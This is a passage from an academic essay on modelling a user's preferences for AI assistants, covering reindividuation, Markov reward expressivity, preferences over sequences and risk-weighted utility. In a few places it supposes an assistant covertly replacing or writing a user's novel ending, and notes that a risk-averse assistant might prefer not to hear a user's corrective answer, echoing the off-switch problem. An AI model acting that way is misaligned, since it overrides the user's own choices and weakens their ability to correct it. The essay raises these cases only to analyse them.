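H without cowardice ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H with cowardice

Philosophers call this finer description reindividuation. An assistant that knows the four outcomes can tell what Maurice wants. If it knew only the three labels, it would class him with Russell's pizza customer, as someone whose preferences it cannot fully satisfy.

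Values that depend on options not taken are harder for a ranking over futures to capture. Sen pointed out that a person who fasts differs from one who starves, even if both eat exactly the same, because the person who fasts could have eaten. A list of what Ruth does each evening leaves out what else she could have done. An assistance game already includes some of this information in its transition rule and its list of the actions available to her. If the states are detailed enough to show whether the assistant's writing function works, the ranking can favour histories in which she could have used it and did not.

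Whether some options are really open to a person depends on what the assistant would have done. Suppose Ruth writes a happy ending and the assistant leaves it alone, but it would have quietly replaced a bleak one. The actual history shows no interference, but she did not really have a choice of endings. The description must therefore include the assistant's program, or some other record of how it would have responded. Designers could add that to the state, and the future being ranked would then contain facts about what would have happened as well as what did.

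So the reply seems to work in principle, since I know of no process value that a sufficiently detailed description would have to leave out. The problem is that the freedom to add detail also lets in many other things.

### A ranking that fits any behaviour

Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He just dislikes the thought of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. This looks like plain inconsistency, but the method that helped Maurice also works for Herb. Count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, and the preferences run in a straight line:

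Fiat (against Renault) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (against Volkswagen)

Anyone can reconcile any cycle of choices with transitivity by describing the outcomes more finely. If there is no limit on how finely they may do this, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, and Broome concluded that it becomes an empty requirement.

Shah has made a similar point about utility functions. Take any agent, and write down what it would do after every possible history. Then define

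U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Because U is built from the agent's own actions, whatever the agent does maximizes it, even if the agent is a robot that only twitches. Shah was arguing against the idea that theorems about consistent choice show that an intelligent machine must pursue goals, but the construction applies equally to people. Suppose Ruth writes on Monday, deletes a chapter by accident on Tuesday and writes again on Wednesday. Her actions score 3 out of 3 under the U built from them, and any other sequence scores less. If this U described her objectives, she would have wanted to delete the chapter.

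An assistant that gave all such functions equal probability would learn nothing useful by watching her. For every ranking that fits those three evenings and puts writing above deleting on Thursday, another fits them just as well and puts deleting above writing. The two differ only in how they rank what happens after the evenings the assistant has seen. On Thursday the assistant would still think she was equally likely to prefer either, and another year of evenings would not help it work out her preference on the next one.

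Ngo illustrates the resulting dilemma with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences concern only which city they are in, the trip wasted $150. If they concern whole histories, the traveller may enjoy the round trip itself. Ranking states lets us call some behaviour inconsistent, but it excludes reasonable goals, such as having a book read for a thousand years. If we rank histories instead, those goals are allowed, but no observed behaviour can count as inconsistent. The research organization AI Impacts makes the same point with an airline that boasts of having "money pumped" a customer, which means getting someone to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they began. The customer isn't worried, because they wanted the journey.

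This does not show that Russell's definition is empty. The construction works because an observer sees only one history, and Ngo distinguishes that situation from one where we could ask which of any two lotteries the agent prefers. Shah has also accepted that maximizing expected utility constrains an agent once we specify everything it would do in other circumstances. The two-films test relies on such hypothetical choices. If Ruth could watch three complete films and her preferences were circular, she could not explain this by something the films left out. She would have to say that comparing them changed their value.

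But no assistant will ever have Ruth's answers about every pair of films. It has to infer her ranking from some of her behaviour, and the emptiness is still a problem there because many different rankings would fit that evidence.

### Limits on how finely to describe

Broome's own solution, as Filipović reports it, is to treat two outcomes as distinct only when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Another version keeps the outcomes separate but requires people to be indifferent between them when no justifier distinguishes them. Broome treats the two versions as essentially the same condition. Cowardice is a justifier for Maurice if staying at home really would be cowardly. Who wrote Ruth's last chapters is surely a justifier too. The fact that Volkswagen happened to be the alternative is not a justifier for an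 investor who wants only a high return.

This gives sensible verdicts in clear cases, but somebody has to decide which preferences are justified. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) directs the argument at followers of David Hume, who hold that no single preference is irrational in itself. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences, such as cycles, are irrational. Broome argues that they cannot hold this view without also judging whether single preferences are rational. Russell's account faces the same argument. He wants machines to satisfy people's preferences without a built-in moral code, but a list of the differences that people may reasonably care about would be at least a small part of such a code.

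Unclear cases are also easy to find. Filipović, developing a worry of the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, supposes that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. We can't know whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome until we know whether it is a good reason for his preference, and the principle was meant to settle that question. Ruth might likewise want to write her last page in green ink because her grandmother used it, and an assistant with a strict list might treat the ink as irrelevant. Filipović asks why a person should accept a rule that makes her give up something she values more, and I find it hard to see how the assistant could answer Ruth.

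Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, instead leaves the description of outcomes to the person choosing. On this view, decision theory assumes from the start that each outcome includes everything relevant to that person, so nobody can justify a cycle of preferences afterwards by adding detail. A separate theory must explain what makes a description good. Including everything relevant to the person is close to Russell's definition of a complete future. Filipović objects that Herb's odd feelings about Volkswagen are relevant to Herb, so they would go into the description and his cycle would be allowed.

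The philosopher James Dreier proposed testing preferences with choices that could never arise. Maurice can imagine staying at home with no cowardice involved and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would not, his preferences really are inconsistent. Mamou replies that the answer can mislead, because someone with the same cycle might have a different reason for it, such as homesickness in Rome, and fail the test even though their preferences make sense. Filipović adds that Herb could probably pass. The test looks too weak to define rationality, but its questions would be useful for an assistant to ask. Filipović suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some areas of life and not in others.

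An assistant can use a weaker limit than any of these, because it only has to judge which preferences are likely, not which are justified. Hardly anyone wants to delete a chapter of their own novel on alternate Tuesdays, so the assistant's prior can give that objective a tiny probability. Ruth's three evenings are then good evidence that Tuesday was an accident. With this prior, "Ruth is maximizing utility" has content again, but that content comes from assumptions about people, not from the mathematics of utility.

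The set of objectives must still include the right features. If the assistant considers only the quality of the text, its sales and the hours Ruth spends at her desk, it will conclude that it should write the ending. Watching her will not correct this, because she can't react to help she never notices. The assistant would have to ask her or find other evidence, such as her having once turned down a ghostwriter.

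The assistant should probably also ask for Ruth's reasons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a bare ranking does not represent. Ruth might want to write the ending herself because she enjoys writing, because she wants the achievement, or because she thinks it dishonest to put her name on someone else's work. For any of these reasons, she would rank her own ending above one the assistant wrote secretly. But if the assistant offered to write the ending openly and share the credit, only the objection about honesty would disappear.

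## From a ranking of futures to a sum of rewards

Ruth's ranking of complete futures can reflect almost anything she cares about, including how her novel gets finished. Russell defines objectives over complete futures, but an assistance game uses a discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, instead of the ranking. Each reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and actions. An assistant that uses these sums will ignore any part of Ruth's ranking that they cannot reproduce.

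### What adding up assumes

Economists used the same kind of formula long before AI researchers did. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, give the general version, in which a sequence of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ has the value

V = w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + … + wₙu(xₙ)

The function u measures how good each outcome is by itself, and the weights w set how much each period counts. With constant discounting, each weight is the same fraction, γ, of the one before. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value.

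In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for the discounted formula to hold. One condition is separability, which means that the choice between two sequences does not depend on the periods they share. Suppose Ruth will spend the winter at home, and would rather have spring at the coast and summer in the capital than the reverse. She must then prefer the same order if she will spend the winter abroad. Another condition is stationarity. If she prefers one plan to another, she must still prefer it when both are delayed by a year and that added first year is the same for both. Together with some technical conditions, separability and stationarity give a constant discount factor.

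Neither condition follows from completeness or transitivity. Ruth could compare every pair of futures, with no cycles in her preferences, and still care about how the parts of a life fit together.

A single discount factor is also restrictive if she is more patient about some things than others. Suppose that each year's delay reduces the weight she gives to comfort by half, but the weight she gives to her craft by only a tenth. She can give up two units of comfort for one unit of craft. If the exchange happens today, she refuses, because 1 is less than 2. If it happens in three years, she accepts, because the craft is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 to her now and the comfort only 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. Under a Markov reward with one discount factor, she would have to make the same choice whenever the exchange happened. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires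 Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves more generally that no Markov reward can consistently combine objectives whose discount factors may differ while satisfying a few plausible axioms.

Pitis's earlier article, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), lets the discount depend on the state and action, and temporarily exceed 1. It cites a review of research on human behaviour that concluded that discounted additive utility "has little empirical support". Pitis adds that this does not make discounting wrong as a standard, since people often act irrationally. But the poor fit matters for an assistant that has to learn from what people do, whether or not they are rational.

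### One wonderful day or five pleasant ones

Russell gives an example of a preference that seems inconsistent with adding up rewards. One future has five periods worth 10 each, for a total of 50. Another has one period worth 40 and four worth 0, for a total of 40. A person may prefer the second, perhaps because one wonderful period is worth more to them than several pleasant ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described such conflicts as a difference between two selves. The experiencing self lives through each moment, while the remembering self judges the episode afterwards and makes the decisions. The remembering self may choose the second future because it leaves a better memory, even though its moments add up to less.

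Discounting cannot explain the preference. For the single peak to win, the discount factor would have to satisfy

40γ² > 10(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

Dividing by 10γ² gives 4 > 1 + (γ + 1/γ) + (γ² + 1/γ²). Each bracketed sum is at least 2 for any positive γ, so the right-hand side is at least 5 and the inequality fails. Other weights don't work either if the person would choose the peak whichever day it fell on, because each of the five days would then need more than a quarter of the total weight, which is impossible.

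Even so, the example does not rule out a sum of rewards. If the numbers measure how pleasant each day feels, the designer can choose rewards that are not proportional to pleasure. If the day of 40 gets a reward of 60 and the other rewards stay the same, the future with the peak wins by 60 to 50. So the example shows only that the value of a life is not its total pleasure. To rule out every sum of rewards, an example would need the value of one period to depend on what happens in the others.

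### An ordering that no Markov reward can express

Suppose Ruth has a free weekend and can spend each day either writing or visiting her father. She wants to do both, in either order, and likes a weekend with only one of them less. The states are Saturday and Sunday. Her preferences place two demands on the rewards:

- Father then writing beats father then father, so R(Sunday, writing) > R(Sunday, father).
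- Writing then father beats writing then writing, so R(Sunday, father) > R(Sunday, writing).

Saturday's reward and any positive discount factor cancel from both sides of each comparison. The remaining requirements contradict each other, so no Markov reward can express this ordinary preference.

The case is a household version of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where the task is to take each of two actions exactly once. In another example from the paper, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. If the robot's state is only its position, no Markov reward makes the four ways of doing this better than every alternative.

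Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can't infer from random tasks how often human preferences fail in this way, but Ruth's weekend suggests that examples are easy to find.

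Abel and colleagues check efficiently whether a suitable reward exists by turning the desired ordering into a set of linear inequalities, which a standard algorithm either solves, producing such a reward, or shows to have no solution. A designer who already knows the ordering can use this method, but an assistant is still trying to learn the ordering. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that fits everything Ruth does at home might therefore fail at the coast, even if her preferences stay the same.

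Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. Preferences over lotteries of histories must satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, plus an axiom about time that they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two continuations, A and B, and put the same step t before each. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

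u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. An earlier step may make the difference between A and B matter less, but cannot reverse it. The five axioms hold exactly when the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. Ruth's weekend breaks the fifth axiom, because a Saturday of writing reverses her preference about Sunday.

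*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a weaker condition, that a shared first step never changes which continuation the person prefers. Under this condition, each step adds a reward and multiplies the value of everything after it. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom. The weaker condition allows more preferences than ordinary discounting does, but Ruth's weekend still violates it.

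Abel and colleagues found that rewards fail in a different way when two policies differ only in a state the machine never reaches. Both policies lead to the same history, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals concern histories, which rules out such preferences. Their assumption excludes any preference Ruth might have about whether the assistant would have replaced a bleak ending, unless the designer again makes the assistant's program part of the state.

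### Giving the reward a memory

If Ruth has a utility for every history, a reward that depends on the past can always reproduce it. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward for a step t after history h can simply be the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards is the utility of the whole history, up to a constant. But computing them may require a memory of everything that has happened, which no limited machine can keep.

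Many preferences need much less memory than that. For Ruth's weekend, the state on Sunday has to record only what she did on Saturday. The reward is 1 if she does the other activity on Sunday and 0 if she repeats Saturday's. Ngo's goal of having a book read every year for a thousand years needs a count of the years and one flag, which is set the first time a year passes without a reader. The reward comes at the end if the flag was never set.

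A reward machine organizes this kind of memory into a small set of modes, with rules for switching between them when certain events occur. The reward depends on the current mode as well as the current step. Linear temporal logic does something similar with formulas about whole sequences, built from words such as "eventually" and "always". The formula "eventually Ruth writes, and eventually she visits her father" is true of the two weekends she likes and false of the other two. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that both methods can express an ordering of this form, which Markov rewards cannot.

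The same comparison includes an ordering of three options, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, that Markov rewards can express but temporal logic cannot. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a given history, so a single formula can sort histories into only two classes. Two classes are enough to record whether she did both, but hardly enough to rank lives.

It is difficult for an assistant to know which facts about the past to remember. Suppose its state on Sunday leaves out what Ruth did on Saturday, and it sees her write on about half her Sundays and visit her father on the rest. Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of noisy choice, then implies that the two activities are worth about the same to her on a Sunday. The assistant would therefore treat booking her a whole weekend of writing as harmless. More weekends of the same kind would make it more confident in this mistake, even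 though the data show how her choice on Sunday depends on what she did on Saturday.

### How people judge sequences

Ruth's weekend shows that reasonable preferences can violate separability. Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people's preferences do so in practice. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners, and 86 percent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they were choosing the order in which to have both dinners, 57 percent put the Greek dinner first.

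Wanting the best dinner last is consistent with addition, since the weights could grow over time instead of shrinking. But no fixed weights fit both majorities, because the first choice requires more weight on the earlier date and the second requires more on the later one. The pattern was the same when the other dinner was a meal at home, which is what most people would have had anyway, so just mentioning that meal was enough to change the answer.

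Another question asked 48 museum visitors in Chicago to schedule one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt. When the weekends were consecutive, 90 percent chose to see the aunt first, but only 52 percent did when the weekends were 26 weeks apart. If later weekends counted for more at a constant rate, the longer gap should have strengthened the preference. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people treat events close together as a sequence, which they want to get better over time, and consider events far apart separately.

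Their best evidence against separability concerns spreading treats out. They showed 51 visitors these plans for five Saturdays, with meals at home on all the others:

| Plan | First Saturday | Third Saturday | Fifth Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | French dinner | Home | Home |
| B | Home | French dinner | Home |
| C | French dinner | Home | Lobster dinner |
| D | Home | French dinner | Lobster dinner |

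Plans A and B have the same fifth Saturday, and so do plans C and D. Under separability, anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. But 88 percent of the visitors preferred B to A and only 49 percent preferred D to C, so at least 39 percent violated separability. When a plan ends with a lobster dinner, having the French dinner at the start spreads the treats more evenly.

Loewenstein and Prelec proposed a formula that allows for this:

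Value = Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|

The gap dₜ is what the person would have received by time t if the same total had been spread evenly, minus what they have actually received by then. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means they like even spreading. The resulting ranking is still complete and transitive, even though the formula isn't a sum of separate rewards.

In Russell's example, the steady week has no gaps, so the formula gives it a value of 50. The gaps for the single peak are 8, 16, −16, −8 and 0, so its value is 40 + 48σ. The single peak is therefore worth more than the steady week only if σ is above about 0.21, which describes someone who likes unevenness. But σ has to be negative to explain the dinner choices, so people like the museum visitors should favour the steady week by an even larger margin than a plain sum would suggest. They care about the shape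 of a sequence, as Russell's imagined person does, but prefer a different shape.

Memory cannot explain the dinner results, because everyone was planning future meals. The taste for spreading meals out looks like a real preference about the shape of a sequence, though only for small pleasures. The taste for improvement is harder to interpret, but some of it probably comes from savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something. A reward function could count that pleasure in the weeks when the person feels it, if the state records what they expect. The effect of mentioning a meal at home suggests that some people had no settled ranking of the dates.

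An experiment that Kahneman and three colleagues published in 1993 provides much stronger evidence for an error of memory. They had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the long one.

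The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, so it is worse by any sum of momentary discomfort. The participants' choices fit the peak-end rule, under which people remember an episode mainly by its most intense and final moments, with little regard for how long it lasted. Participants tended to remember the long trial as less uncomfortable, so most were probably trying to avoid pain and misjudging which trial had less of it. It is also possible to knowingly accept 30 more seconds of milder pain for a better memory. But for participants who misjudged the pain, an assistant that booked the long trial would follow their choice without serving their goal.

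In 2001 the psychologists Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi asked people to rate the life of a fictional woman, Jen. In one version she was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly, at either 30 or 60. In another she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less so than before. People rated the longer life as less desirable. When her life was very unhappy, adding five less unhappy years improved the ratings.

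Participants read a short biography, so they were not remembering an experience. Their ratings could express a real view that a life should end at its height, but two further results make this doubtful as a full explanation. Participants also thought that the extra pleasant years lowered Jen's total happiness, which is impossible if those years were happy at all. And their ratings were almost the same whether she had 30 happy years or 60. They seem to have answered a question about the total by judging how good a typical part of the life was, which is an error of arithmetic rather than memory. The ratings of desirability may still contain some genuine concern for the shape of a life, which the experiment cannot separate from the error.

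### Choosing between fragments

Both of the films in Russell's thought experiment run to the end. In practice, developers show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. A clip stops partway, and the viewer may choose it for what it contains or for what it seems to lead to. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three models of how people make this choice:

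| Model | Score for a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards within the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | For each action, its long-run value minus that of the best action available |
| Bootstrapped return | The rewards within the clip, plus the value the person expects after it ends |

Suppose one clip shows Ruth spending a month on a boatbuilding course, and another shows her spending it in her current job. The month on the course is worth 2 to her, and the month at work is worth 5. She expects the future after the course to be worth 30 and the future after the month at work to be worth 20. The totals are 32 and 25, so she picks the course.

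An assistant that assumes partial return will conclude that Ruth enjoys the course more than her job, and might enrol her in one course after another. Cumulative advantage avoids this mistake by taking the future into account, but it assumes that her beliefs about the future are correct. If Ruth expects the local boatyard to hire her and the assistant knows that the yard is closing, an assistant that assumes cumulative advantage can explain her choice only by supposing that she values the course itself. An assistant that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to her high expectations of what will follow, and could then tell her that the yard is closing.

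One choice is not enough to separate her goals from her beliefs, but comparisons between clips that end in the same state help. She expects the same future after both clips, so her choice depends only on the rewards inside them. Marklund and Van Roy also show that assuming bootstrapped return is safe even if people ignore the future, because the assistant can learn that the expected value after every clip is the same. But if people do look ahead, an assistant that assumes partial return will generally learn the wrong reward.

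Their main theorem is that, under two axioms, if a reward and expected values fit all of a person's choices between clips, that reward also ranks lotteries over infinite futures correctly. This is encouraging for Russell's definition, because it means that choices between clips can reveal a ranking of entire futures. But one of the axioms is that some Markov reward expresses the person's ranking, and Ruth's weekend violates this unless the state includes enough memory.

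Under the other axiom, the person ranks clips by ranking the futures they imagine following each clip. The axiom also requires that the starting point of an imagined future have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. That requirement seems reasonable for a robot that repeats similar tasks, where the effects of a bad start wear off. It is much less plausible for someone deciding whether to finish a novel. If the state includes whether the book exists, a clip in which Ruth burns the only manuscript makes a permanent difference, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the assistant will learn how much she valued the book.

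## Risk and the strength of preference between futures

How much Ruth prefers one future to another matters when her assistant has to take a risk on her behalf. Suppose a boatyard has one apprenticeship and will consider only people who have already left their jobs. If Ruth resigns and gets the place, she has future A, building boats by the sea. If she resigns and doesn't get it, she has future C, the office job she dislikes in the capital, which is the only work left. If she never applies, she keeps future B, her present job near her father. She has an even chance of getting the place, and she ranks A above B and B above C.

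This ranking doesn't settle whether she should apply. If the utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, applying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.9, so she should keep B. If the utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0, the ranking and the expected utility of applying are the same, but she should apply because 0.5 is more than 0.1. An assistant that was certain of the order of the three futures but knew nothing else could therefore not advise her.

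### Reading utilities from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which such numbers exist. Let L, M and N be lotteries over complete futures, where a certain future counts as a lottery with one outcome. The conditions, or axioms, are:

1. Completeness: Ruth's ordering has no gaps, even between lotteries.
2. Transitivity: the earlier rule for futures also holds for lotteries.
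3. Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
4. Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every N and every p above 0. The same goes for indifference.

Some critics reject completeness because it rules out incomparable futures, but most of the dispute about risk concerns independence. Independence requires Ruth to ignore the chances that two lotteries share when she compares them. It resembles separability, which the dinner experiments put in doubt and which requires her to ignore the periods that two sequences share.

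If all four axioms hold, every future has a utility such that Ruth always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof finds the utilities with the question that gave B a utility of 0.8: what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be exactly as good? Continuity guarantees an answer for every future ranked between A and C. Suppose that in future D she keeps her job but has a long commute, and her answer for D is 0.6. Now take a coin toss between B and D. By independence, she can swap each of them for its equivalent gamble without making the toss better or worse. Only A and C are then left as possible results, and the chance of A is

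0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

Every lottery over these futures reduces in this way to a single chance of A, which is the lottery's expected utility, and Ruth prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

The choice of 1 and 0 for A and C was arbitrary. If the assistant multiplies every utility by 50 and adds 10, then A, B and C become 60, 50 and 10. Every expected utility changes in the same way, so the choices between lotteries stay the same. The step from C to B is still four times the step from B to A. But it is meaningless to say that B is 80 percent as good as A, because on the new scale the figure would be 83 percent. Ruth's choices therefore fix her utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point, the two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is why *The Off-Switch Game* could give switching off a utility of 0 without assuming anything about how good it is.

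### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

Ruth may have answered 0.8 because she finds B nearly as good as A, or because she finds B a good deal worse but still doesn't want to risk C. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates these motives with two examples in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin toss between $100 and $0. In expected utility theory, this means that the first $50 adds more utility than the second for both of them. That is true of Alice, but it treats Bob's caution as if he valued the second $50 less.

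Philosophers disagree about whether this is an error. Realists think that utility measures how much a person values something, apart from any choices, so the theory misdescribes Bob. Constructivists think it is only the quantity whose average a person's choices maximize, so there is nothing else about Bob for the theory to misdescribe. Many people's choices violate the four axioms, but if Ruth's satisfied them, an assistant could side with the constructivists, because the numbers would then predict all her choices between lotteries, whatever her reasons were.

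### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that have troubled the theory ever since. Imagine drawing one ticket from a hundred. The four lotteries pay as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

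According to Buchak, most people prefer L4 to L3, because L4 guarantees a million and L3 could leave them with nothing. They also prefer L1 to L2, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But preferring L4 to L3 requires

0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0)

and preferring L1 to L2 requires the opposite. No utilities satisfy both. The last column is the same within each pair, so anyone who obeys independence must ignore it, and the first two columns of the two pairs are identical.

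"Most people" may be too strong. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) cites two experiments that found the pattern in a large minority of participants. In MacCrimmon's 1968 study, about 40 percent chose this way. In Oliver's 2003 study, which used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 did. Even so, an assistant that assumes expected utility could not represent the preferences of a large share of its users.

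### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Buchak's alternative adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less.

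Suppose Ruth has r(p) = p² and that A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0. Applying to the boatyard is worth 0 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so she keeps B, which is worth 0.4. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would value applying at 0.5 and resign. Squaring the probability means that Ruth values a gamble at the average utility she would get if she played it twice and kept the worse result.

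With more outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, compares a dull, stable job worth 4 with a start-up that has a 20 percent chance of being worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, just above the stable job. With r(p) = p² its value is

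1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10

and the stable job wins easily. The same risk function fits the Allais choices. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then L4 is worth 1 and L3 is worth 0.9901, while L1 is worth 0.02 and L2 only 0.0121.

Buchak proved a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's from weaker axioms. A person's preferences still determine cardinal utilities, up to scale and zero point, but they also determine the risk function, which the assistant has to account for when it infers those utilities. If Ruth is indifferent between B and an 80 percent chance of A, with C otherwise, and r(p) = p², the utility of B is 0.8² = 0.64 instead of 0.8. The step from C to B is then about 1.8 times the step from B to A, instead of four times.

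The assistant could tell the two readings apart by asking Ruth what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good as a coin toss between A and B. If she maximizes expected utility, the answer is 0.9. If she squares probabilities, it is about 0.85. The assistant would need very precise answers to detect this difference. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that hypothetical choices between gambles do not predict real ones and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results.

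### Whether such caution is irrational

Defenders of expected utility have three main replies. One is that the Allais lotteries leave out regret. Someone who turned down a certain million and won nothing might feel much worse than someone who won nothing when that was likely anyway. If so, the $0 in L3 is a worse outcome than the $0 in L1, and both of the usual preferences can be consistent with maximizing expected utility. Complete futures already include regret, so this reply works for people who would feel it. It doesn't explain the preference of Bob, who may expect no regret and just want a guarantee.

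To account for Bob, the theorist has to describe each outcome by its place in the gamble. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that unlimited detail of this kind would let the theory fit any preferences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found a restricted version that avoids this problem by multiplying each outcome's utility by its risk weight and dividing by its probability. Buchak accepts that the method is consistent but objects that the new numbers do not correspond to anything the person cares about. For an even gamble between utilities of 1 and 0 with r(p) = p², winning scores 0.5 and losing scores 0. Adding 1 to both original utilities should change nothing, since the zero point is arbitrary, but it raises winning to 1 and losing to 1.5, as if the person would rather lose.

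Another reply is that people who depart from expected utility make inconsistent plans. Rhoda, Buchak's example of someone with r(p) = p², prefers L4 to L3 if her utilities for the three prizes are 0, 1 and 2. Before she chooses, a stranger offers her a few dollars to hear whether her ticket is numbered 12 or above. If it is, both lotteries pay $1 million. If it isn't, she must choose between a certain million, worth 1 to her, and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65. She will take the gamble. So if she hears the hint, she will follow L3, even though she preferred L4 beforehand.

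If Rhoda gives no thought to her later choice, she ends up with L3 and the few dollars, although she could have had L4 with the same money. If she predicts her later choice and treats it as fixed, she refuses both the hint and the money. If she makes a plan and keeps to it, she takes the money and then the certain million. Buchak agrees that ignoring the later choice is irrational. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that refusing the hint is irrational too, because L4 with the money was available. Buchak's answer depends on how we think of a person over time. If Rhoda's later self is like another person, whose choices she can predict but not make, then L4 with the money is not an option for her. If she is a single agent over time, she should keep to her plan, and then she loses nothing.

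I think this clears Rhoda of inconsistency but leaves her assistant with a problem. To carry out her plan, it would have to insist on the certain million when Rhoda, having heard the hint, tells it to gamble. The basic off-switch result still holds under Buchak's rule, because waiting for a user who never errs and knows the action's utility is at least as good in every possible case, and the rule ranks such an option at least as high. But if the user's answer would settle only part of the uncertainty, a cautious assistant could want to avoid hearing it for the same reason Rhoda wants to avoid the hint.

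Critics also point to sure losses. Suppose Jacob values each extra dollar equally and has r(p) = p². He would pay at most 9 cents for a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3, and would want at least 51 cents to take the other side. One bookmaker offers to sell him the bet for 10 cents, and another offers to buy it from him for 50. If he judges each offer alone, he refuses both and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak replies that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should judge them together, and then he will accept both.

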